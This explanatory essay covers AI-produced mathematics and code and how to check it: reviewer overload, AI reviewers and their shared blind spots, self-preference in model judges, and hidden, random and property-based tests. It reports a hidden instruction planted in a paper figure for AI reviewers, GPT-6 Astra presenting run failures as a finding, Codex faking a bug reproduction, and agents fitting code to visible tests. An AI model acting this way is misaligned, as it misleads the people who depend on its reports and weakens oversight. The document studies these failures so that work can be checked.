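On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems in mathematics and computer science. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Disclosing the number of attempts makes the release easier to judge. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer who submits many AI-written papers to conferences can announce the acceptances without mentioning the rejections.

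The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error, which invalidated an argument in that paper and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers, and he suspected people would find more.

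About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is very weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because the withdrawals all came from one mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. A better reason to trust Lean here is that its kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

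A paper can have Lean code without Lean having checked its main result. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the Lean proofs were finished. As of November, people had not systematically run the tests he recommends, though he had no reason to think that any would fail.

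More recently, OpenAI presented a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture is that any space that can be stretched or squeezed into a four-dimensional sphere without tearing must also have the sphere's smooth structure, which determines which curves and functions on it count as smooth. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), OpenAI also released a Lean proof that one exception exists, and a separate report on compiling the code records that Lean accepted it. One exception is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many exceptions, which the Lean theorem does not cover.

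AI has proved major results in mathematics, and anyone with a large enough computer can check many of the proofs. People who think they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot use similar technology, and some also have the model write their mathematics, but they usually lack a precise statement and a check that could reject it. For example, nobody can write the theory that "consciousness is recursive" in Lean, so Lean can't reject it.

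### Correct results that nobody understands

A correct proof may still not be worth much. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a joint declaration about this. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field a week earlier. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published the text on his blog. Tao (2026) writes in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". The medallists object to AI companies using these problems as a benchmark.

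第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, explains the reasoning. Famous problems serve as landmarks, and solving one has usually required a new idea. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea, until students could learn it and others could use it elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair proxy for understanding, which is the real goal. A company that tries to solve as many problems as possible can raise that number without adding much understanding, so the number stops being a good proxy.

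The declaration also criticizes companies for rushing to announce solutions, leaving too little time to write them up properly, work out what is new, and credit earlier work. It also raises a concern about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that a whole community may have to interpret a machine's proof, as was already the case with some human proofs.

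The disagreement is mostly about whether understanding can come after the proof. If mathematicians can extract the ideas from a finished proof, a correct but obscure one is still a good start, and they at least know they aren't wasting time on a false theorem. But if they learn mainly by searching for the proof themselves, they lose some of that learning when a machine finds it first. The 722 papers are too recent to settle this. They do support the complaint about haste, since OpenAI had to withdraw three within a day and published some Lean code that left out the main result. A company could avoid such mistakes by waiting a few months, whichever side is right about understanding.

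The same question of value comes up outside mathematics. A reader of eggsyntax's post gave the example of a theory that there are 20 people in a classroom, which is new and easy to test by counting, but which nobody needs. eggsyntax replied that importance is harder to judge objectively than validity and left it out of the guide. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the same problem when strangers submit pull requests that are technically valid but useless. No automatic check can reject this kind of work, so people have to spend time reviewing it.

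### The load on reviewers

A specialist who needed two weeks to read each of OpenAI's 722 papers would need about 30 years of work to read them all. Ordinary researchers are also writing more. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied about two million papers from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. They detected the use of language models from the wording and compared researchers' output before and after they seemed to have started using one. Output rose by about a third on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half on the other two servers, which cover biology and the social sciences.

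The study also found that good writing had become a worse guide to quality. Among papers that people had probably written themselves, those with more complex language were more likely to be published in a journal, but among papers written with a model's help, they were less likely to be. Busy readers could once sort papers partly by how well they were written, but doing so can now mislead them.

The models may not account for the whole increase in output, because researchers may start using one when they already have several papers to write. The data also end in 2024, before agents could carry out a whole project. Some of the gain is clearly good for science, because it was largest among researchers who probably speak English as a second language, whose work may have been just as good before but harder to publish.

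Reviewers were not very consistent even before AI-assisted submissions. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a fresh round of judging would have turned down about half of the papers that got in. Someone who can produce papers with little effort can take advantage of this inconsistency by submitting many. If a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives a 65% chance that at least one is accepted.

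Overworked reviewers may also hand the job to a model, and some authors count on it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The publisher retracted the paper. Authors, editors and reviewers evidently also sometimes skip simple checks, such as looking up a reference, which takes a minute. An audit of biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 found that one in 277 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

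### Limits on submissions

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit only two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), its staff called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, but it affects only people who would have submitted three or more papers in a month, so it can't do much if most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two. It also restricts productive, careful researchers as much as people who post whatever an agent writes.

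The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors may use AI to write their papers, and reviewers may use it too. But authors may submit at most five papers, the conference publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.

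Publishing the names makes a careless submission embarrassing even if the committee rejects it. This doesn't seem to have discouraged many people, at least in the first year. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, while the two previous editions had drawn about 800. The video tests whether an author understands the paper, which Lean cannot do. It is a weak test of the proof's correctness, since someone can clearly explain an argument that contains a sign error. Recording the video also takes some of the author's time, whereas an agent can write another paper without the author's attention.

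## Can a second AI supply the missing criticism?

An agent can read a long paper or program in minutes, so people who can't get a human reviewer often ask a second agent to review their work. They usually want adversarial review, in which the reviewer tries to find flaws. The common arrangements differ in what information the reviewer has and in what its instructions or training encourage, which is the nearest thing a model has to an incentive.

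| Reviewer | Information, compared with the author's | Incentive, compared with the author's |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same session | The same, including the reasons for every choice | New instructions to find faults, but the same training |
| The same model in a new session | Only the work, and sometimes the original request | The same training, but no earlier answers to defend |
| A different model | The work, plus whatever it learned from different training data | Different training, which may reward different habits |
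| A model trained as a critic | The work | Training that rewards finding real faults |
| Two models debating before a judge | The work and the opponent's arguments | A reward for convincing the judge, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes |

### Asking the same model again

Starting a new session takes almost no effort, and there is some reason to expect it to help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, cites Tsui's research on 14 open models, which often failed to fix errors in their own output but could fix the same errors when they seemed to come from someone else. Song planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them.

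A reviewer in a new session found 27% of the planted errors, and one that had the whole history found 28%. When the model reviewed the work a second time in the same session, it found 23%. It also made about 4.4 complaints per item that matched no planted error, compared with 3.1 in a new session, though some of those complaints may have been about real faults that Song had not planted. A new session seems better than a repeat review in the old one, but not clearly better than a single ordinary review.

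Song's first version made a stronger claim. Song later rechecked the records and found that 92% of the descriptions in one run appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. The AI session running the experiment had also transcribed the results, so nobody could confirm that those descriptions came from the reviewer. After Song excluded the run, the new session's advantage over a single ordinary review was no longer statistically significant.

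A reviewer without the conversation history also can't tell what the author left out. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested this on 47 software designs, each missing three decisions from the conversation that had produced it. A fresh reviewer given that conversation found roughly one more of the three decisions than a reviewer without it, and found the faults visible in the document about as often. A multi-stage review took five times as much machine time as a single fresh review and found no more.

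### Asking a different model

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared three reviewers on the same 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one, and Gemini could revise the rejected answers once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final score |
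|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model from Meta | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini caught the most errors when it reviewed itself, but it also rejected a third of its own correct answers. This did little harm because it kept 15 of those 18 answers when revising and changed only three, all to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18, its score would have been 52 − 18 + 9 = 43, worse than with no review. The OpenAI model rejected fewer answers, and nearly all of the ones it rejected were wrong.

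This was a small pilot, and the difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance. About 16% of the OpenAI model's reviews were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as approvals, which may partly explain why the model rejected so few correct answers. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that counting the errors a reviewer finds is not enough to show whether the reviewer improves the work.

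### Trained critics and debates

Training can reward an AI critic for being right. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained partly on code into which people had inserted bugs. Because the bugs' locations were known, the training could favour critiques that found them over ones that merely sounded convincing. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

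In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent gains by attacking it. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and the system confirmed which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that neither debater could invent. A debate about whether anyone needs a new program usually has no such text to quote.

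Discussion can also be useful because participants respond to it. Tanveer cites a recent experiment on 4,181 mathematics problems in which a dedicated reviewer was more precise than models discussing their answers (0.861 versus 0.644). The team with the reviewer still did worse, because the reviewer's criticisms were less likely to change the final answer.

Models in a debate may also adopt other models' answers or keep their own for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Song cites work by Choi and colleagues, who greatly reduced this bias by removing the labels that showed which model gave each answer.

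### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each of two reviewers misses 20% of them. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 20 flaws that the first one missed, so 4 remain. If their errors are correlated, they tend to miss the same flaws. For example, if the second reviewer misses 70% of what the first one missed, 14 flaws remain, and the second review has removed only 6 flaws instead of 16.

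Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the problem. The second reviewer could miss those 14 flaws and 6 others, which is still 20% in total. The difference appears only when someone compares their results flaw by flaw. With independent mistakes, they would both catch 64 flaws and both miss 4, so their results would match on 68. In the correlated case, they both catch 74 and both miss 14, so their results match on 88. A measure called error consistency expresses this as the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

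(0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.63.

Independent reviewers score 0, and reviewers who always succeed and fail together score 1.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. They applied it to 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less than it seems to, and the benefit could shrink as models improve. But the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and agents reviewing code may not share mistakes to the same degree.

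Many reviewers can also agree on a flaw that isn't there. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 agents, including some told to attack the finding, all agreed that a flaw existed, and a single practical test then showed that it didn't. Even if each agent had a 90% chance of being fooled, 80 independent agents would all be fooled only about once in 4,600 times (0.9^80). The agents were probably not independent, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than their number suggested.

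### Do models prefer their own work?

A reviewer can also notice a fault and still give the work too high a mark. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models. The largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy.

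*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias when models judged medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and it favoured other models from its family by about as much. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the author's name offers little protection.

Some apparent self-preference is poor judgement. A model that gets a problem wrong may approve its own wrong answer because it can't detect the error, and it would approve another model's wrong answer for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing each judge with models of similar ability. On one set of mathematics problems, the measured preference of the same large Qwen model fell from 54% to 20%, and 5 of the 11 models tested showed no preference for their own answers. On a broader multiple-choice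 test, most of the models still showed some preference. A wrong approval does the same harm to someone relying on the review whichever the cause, but a more capable judge would help with poor judgement and might not help with self-preference.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other models had scored as practically equal. Across 20 models, more capable models were not reliably less biased toward their own answers, and were sometimes more biased. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. The study used AI scores to decide which answers were equal, though human experts' groupings agreed with those scores in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases.

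A lenient reviewer does more harm when the work still needs improving. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six recent models had attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model preferred its own version of such work to a better human one, its review would do little to improve the work.

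*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also describes an objective error from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second model that shared this misunderstanding could have praised the finding.

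### AI code review in practice

Many software projects have agents comment on every pull request. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measured how many known defects such reviewers find, using 584 examples, and the best found about a third. Every model did better when it reconsidered its own review. Most of the systems tested could not run the code, so reviewers with better tools may find more. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, but 78% of its comments were useful, so a programmer who reads only the comments could easily think the reviewer is thorough.

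False alarms matter more when most of the code is correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions are faulty, and a reviewer rejects 90 of those along with 48 of the 900 correct ones. About 35% of its rejections would be mistaken. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions and estimated a similar share, 34.7%, if one function in ten is faulty, and 12.1% if three in ten are. These estimates reflect a second look at disputed cases, without which they would be 59.2% and 27.3%. When the researchers repeated 167 reviews that had rejected correct programs, 28 of the rejections became approvals.

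In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* by Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), developers on 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. But the AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions. Multiplying the rates by the totals gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. Developers did not adopt some 73,000 suggestions from AI, compared with about 11,000 from people.

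Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of the unused AI suggestions that had received a reply. About 29% were wrong. For another 24%, the developers had fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer may still have helped. Nearly all the AI comments were about code defects or improvements. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why something had been removed. Such questions can reveal that the author no longer knows the answer.

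Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, report much higher figures. Developers marked as resolved 72.9% of comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from OpenAI's Codex. But anyone on the project can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, so this is a looser measure than adoption. Conversely, in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions the researchers read, the developer had accepted the agent's advice. The most common objections were that the code was deliberately written that way and that the agent was wrong. The paper is inconsistent about which years its data cover.

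### When software decides that the work is finished

In these projects, a person usually still decides what to do with a comment. *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher's essay of June 2026, describes systems that leave this decision to software. A program takes a task from a queue and gives it to an agent. When the agent stops, the program decides whether the task is finished, often by querying another model. If the answer is no, the program sends the agent a new message, starts a fresh session or passes the task to another machine.

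If an agent keeps trying until a judge approves its work, a mediocre judge can let through many wrong results. Suppose 20% of the agent's attempts are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. On each attempt, the chance of a correct approval is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance of a mistaken one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the attempts are independent, the loop will almost certainly end in an approval within ten tries, but 47% of approved results will be wrong. Allowing more tries makes approval more likely but doesn't improve the approved work. If the judge approved only 1% of wrong attempts, about 4% of approved results would be wrong.

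Real attempts are not independent, because the agent sees the judge's objections. Those objections can improve the work or teach the agent what the judge will accept. Ronacher complains that agents respond to each failure by adding another local safeguard instead of making the failure impossible. A judge that considers one safeguard at a time may approve them all even as the program becomes harder to understand.

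Ronacher nevertheless finds these loops astonishingly good for some jobs, even with another model as the judge. Relying on such a judge is reasonable when a person will inspect the result or throw it away, as with an experiment or a search for ideas. He also expects maintainers to need their own loops, because attackers and security researchers will run agents against their software continuously, and people alone can't sort through all the resulting reports.

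### When a second agent counts as an external check

A second session of the same model is rarely an external check, since the maker writes its instructions, chooses what it sees and can ignore its answer. Using another company's model helps only partly, because the maker still has all of this control. Zhong and colleagues found that most agent reviews of agent-written code lacked even this partial independence, since the same agent had written the code in 94% of those conversations.

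Who runs the AI reviewer matters as well as which model it is. If a maintainer has an agent review a stranger's pull request, the stranger faces an external check, because the stranger can't change the instructions or keep asking until the agent approves. If the maintainer uses the same agent on their own code, the check is internal.

An agent can also bring in outside evidence, for example by running a new program on a customer's old records and comparing the totals with the customer's accounts. The accounts provide the external check, and the agent only carries it out. Someone still has to confirm that the agent really made the comparison, because agents can fake demonstrations. Luu found this when Codex built an artificial browser to reproduce a bug.

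Even an outside reviewer provides external validation only if it could have found the work's faults. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a team can test it on old changes with known defects and count how many it finds. If it finds a third of them, as the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* did, its approval is weak evidence that the next change is sound.

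## Which working methods keep external checks in place?

Even a good reviewer usually sees the work only after someone has built it, but developers can also organise a project so that something outside it tests each part along the way. In *What's Easy Now?* (May 2026), Marc Brooker, who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, argues that agents will eventually find tasks easy if they get accurate feedback and hard if they don't. He notes that they are already great at making programs faster, because a benchmark measures every attempt. They are worse at architecture, where people can recognise good work but not define it, and at programs that do several things at once, where a fault may silently corrupt data.

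He therefore expects agents to find a database's storage engine easier than a website, although most people would guess the opposite. A developer can write down what a storage engine must do and let software check it. Only people can say whether a website is easy to use, and their feedback is slow and inconsistent.

Brooker calls this a hypothesis and offers no measurements. Feedback can also be quick and explicit but still come from inside the loop, as the passing tests did for the plugin that grew for six weeks.

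### Comparison with an oracle

Developers need to rely least on their own judgement when they have an oracle, a trusted source of correct answers that software can automatically compare with the agent's output. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a large project that had one. A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write one from scratch without internet access. In two weeks they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

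Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. At first each agent picked a different failing test and fixed the cause. This stopped working when they reached the kernel, the core of Linux, because compiling it is a single huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle:

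1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the new compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the script gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again.

If one file in 2,844 triggers a fault, repeatedly halving the set of candidate files finds it in at most 12 attempts, because 2^12 (4,096) is greater than 2,844. Agents could now look for different faults at the same time, though they needed a further search for pairs of files that failed only together.

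The compiler still couldn't produce small enough code for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it called GCC for that step. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were buggy. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke older ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations but didn't fully succeed.

Outsiders soon found more problems. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that the new compiler handled all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without an error, but that linking them failed with 40,784 errors. It also compiled the database program SQLite, which gave correct answers but took over two hours to run a benchmark that took 10 seconds when GCC compiled SQLite without optimisation. A single query accounted for nearly all of the two hours, and the other queries together were roughly 15 times slower than with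 GCC. A developer who cares about speed therefore has to measure it as well as check the answers. Within hours of the release, users also reported that the example in the project's instructions did not work on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux.

An oracle can be wrong too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. When two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong, but someone has to find out which. If the agent has learned a mistake from the oracle's published code, the agent and the oracle will agree and nobody will notice the mistake.

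Unlike most new programs, a rewrite can always be compared with an existing version. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving the 535,496 lines of Bun, Anthropic's popular program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The work took 11 days, used about 64 agents at the peak, and cost around $165,000. Bun's existing tests did not depend on the language it was written in, so they worked on both versions. Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed all of these tests, about 60,000 on Linux, and after checking that the agents had not skipped any.

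The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults. In one case, an agent left in a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. Sumner's team fixed all 19, and Willison reports that a stable version came out in the summer. Since Sumner works for the company that sells the model, continued use of the program is better evidence than his praise for it.

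### Tests the agent cannot see

The agents that wrote the C compiler could see most of the tests they had to pass, so they could pass them without building a compiler that worked more generally. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, examined the result in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He concluded that several design choices were aimed at passing the tests, and that the compiler would not work well on programs unlike those in its test suite.

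Developers can guard against an agent fitting its code to the tests by holding back some tests and running them only at milestones. If the agent passes 99% of the visible tests but 70% of the hidden ones, it has probably fitted the code to the visible tests. Hidden tests don't help if their author has misunderstood the task in the same way as the agent. Once a developer tells the agent which hidden test failed and why, that test is no longer hidden, and the developer needs a new one.

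Keeping tests hidden is difficult. In *Science at LLM Speed* (2026), a researcher with a doctorate describes having agents build a program that recognises songs during live concerts by the band Goose. When he also asked the agents to study improvisation, the project grew in several directions, none of which had a final test. He had already published a detector of improvised passages and shown it to two friends when it failed on 44 recordings not used in its development. It had mistaken changes within composed songs for improvisation.

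A live concert can serve as an external check because neither the researcher nor an agent can tune a program to a performance that hasn't happened yet. In August, the song recogniser was tested at a live performance and named the right song at least once for 10 of 12 songs. It also missed songs and changed its guesses at the wrong time. Twelve songs are too few for a good estimate of its accuracy.

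### Randomised and property-based tests

A test generator gives a developer an almost unlimited supply of tests that the agent has never seen. John Regehr's research group wrote two for C compilers, Csmith and YARPGen. Carlini's compiler had passed 99% of most test suites, but according to Regehr (2026), in an early trial it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

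Regehr then ran YARPGen himself. Each time it found a fault, he used another tool to shrink the failing program to a few lines, then gave those lines to OpenAI's agent Codex so it could fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 random programs from each generator ran overnight without failure. Regehr writes that the compiler might have been too specialised for its original tests to be repaired, but it wasn't. Lattner was therefore right that it had overfitted, but probably too pessimistic about how deep the problem went.

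A clean run puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the compiler mistranslated a fraction *p* of such programs, the chance of 200,000 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^200,000. This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3 ÷ 200,000, so the true rate is probably less than 1 in 67,000. But this limit applies only to the kind of C program that the tools generate, and Regehr expects more faults outside it.

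Property-based tests can check software that has no oracle. Each test checks a rule that must hold for every valid input. The developer or an agent writes the rule and a generator of random inputs. For a sorting program, the rule might be that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. A program that drops half the numbers and sorts the rest would pass this test, so a second rule has to require that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input.

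In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had agents write property-based tests for ten established programs. One of these, cronie, runs jobs on a schedule, and its manual says that one setting means every second day of the week from Sunday. An agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual and compared it with cronie on random schedules. cronie listed an upcoming job for midnight on a Monday, when, according to the manual, it should not run.

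The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which matched reports by other people. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3. But someone first had to sort real faults from false alarms. In a random sample of 30 failures, 9 were real, and the two people judging them did not always agree. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) found that 56% of an earlier agent's bug reports on Python packages were valid and 32% were both valid and worth sending to maintainers. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), the best agent found 83% of the planted bugs, while sixteen combinations of models and instructions together found 99.5%.

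These studies measure how many bugs the tests find, not whether projects that use them turn out better. They also cover established software with manuals. In Naziri and colleagues' study, the documentation stated the rule behind 78% of the tests, so those rules came from outside the agent. If an agent invents both a new program and its rules, a property-based test is an internal check, however many random inputs it uses.

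Luu has the most experience of relying on random tests. He worked for a decade at the chip designer Centaur, where about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80% of the machines ran new tests, and the rest reran tests that had found a bug before. Engineers reviewed code only when someone asked and wrote almost no tests by hand. Luu says fewer than one significant bug a year reached users.

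Testing took about 55% of the company's effort. Half of the engineers were testers, and everyone looked for bugs about a tenth of the time, which left 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, for development. The result comes from one person's recollection of a company with expert testers, and random tests may have deserved only part of the credit. Luu says he has since used the method on every kind of software that people told him it wouldn't work for, and that it has worked each time.

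Luu finds agents bad at testing unless someone directs them. When he has an agent write a random tester, the tester usually finds real bugs within minutes but misses basic cases that a person would have covered even in a hurry. Hundreds of changes a day will damage anything the tests don't cover. He has tried to have agents find and close these gaps by themselves, but has not managed it without occasional human input or feedback from released software. He still prefers random testing to asking a model to look for bugs, because in his experience random testing finds more bugs and raises fewer false alarms.

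Agents have made random testing easier to set up. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a search for faults in ptxas, Nvidia's tool for translating graphics-chip programs. Its author expected to find a handful after a few weeks but, with the help of two agents, had 40 mistranslated programs in three days, though some probably had the same cause.

### Success criteria fixed in advance

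Tests can show whether a program meets a standard, but if the developer chooses that standard after seeing the results, almost any result can look like success. Kling (2026) set the standard at the start when he used agents to move part of the Ladybird browser to a new programming language. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. After about two weeks, he had 25,000 lines of code and no new failures in two test suites with about 65,000 tests between them. Kling also directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts, so the result was not due to the criterion alone.

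Fixing a criterion in advance keeps people from changing it later, but doesn't show that the criterion was a good one. People and agents also have to follow it. When the Goose researcher restarted his study of improvisation, he wrote down a method that warned against cutting recordings into fixed ninety-second sections. The agents' first program did so anyway, and nothing in the project flagged the contradiction. By the time he abandoned the analysis, he had put drafts online and given friends listening assignments based on it. Software should enforce such rules wherever possible, for example by rejecting any program that uses a fixed section length.

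*Science at LLM Speed* proposes three questions for judging whether a check is independent: what information it adds that the maker lacked, what unfavourable result it could produce, and which specific claim that result would refute. Suppose a developer asks a friend whether a new app looks good. The friend adds an opinion but probably won't give an unfavourable one, and "looks good" refutes no specific claim. Asking the friend to recover a deleted file within five minutes, without help, is a better check on all three questions.

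### Blind review and early release

Outside reviewers can notice that a program is confusing or that nobody needs it, which no test will reveal. But their judgement is less predictable than a test, and knowing who made the work can influence it. *Science at LLM Speed* recounts a randomised study at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference in which some reviewers received a model's suggestions for improving their reports. Evaluators who did not know which reviews had received this help rated the revised ones as more informative. A developer can similarly give a reviewer an old and a new version of a feature without saying which is which or who wrote them. The developer can also plant a known fault in one version to check how carefully the reviewer looks.

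Real users try things that nobody thought to test. Prisma, which hosts other people's applications, had found that the old version of Bun leaked memory and failed to recover connections after a pause. It tested the unreleased rewrite on the same problems, and the rewrite handled them perfectly. Prisma had its own reasons to want an accurate answer, because it was deciding what its customers' applications would run on.

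Early release is bad at finding rare or silent faults. If a fault affects one user in a hundred, a group of ten users has about a 10% chance of encountering it, and about 300 users are needed for a 95% chance. Users may also encounter a fault without noticing it, as with the corrupted data that worries Brooker. Users who encounter a fault before the developer does may lose something. Luu recommends releasing to a small share of users first while watching error records and support requests. He has built a system that turns support requests into proposed fixes and new tests, which people then review.

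Carlini, Sumner, Kling, Luu and the Goose researcher describe what happened in their own projects. None of the projects had a comparison group, so their accounts show that a method can work but not how much it helps.

### Building a file-synchronisation tool

Suppose a solo developer wants agents to build a program that keeps a folder the same on two computers. This is a risky job for an agent because the worst fault, a lost file, may go unnoticed for months. Before starting, the developer writes down four rules:

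1. When both computers have connected and finished, the two folders are identical.
2. If someone has changed a file on one computer, both get the new version. If people have changed it on both, both versions survive under different names.
3. Deleting a file on one computer removes it from the other only if nobody has changed it there since the last synchronisation.
4. Running the program again changes nothing.

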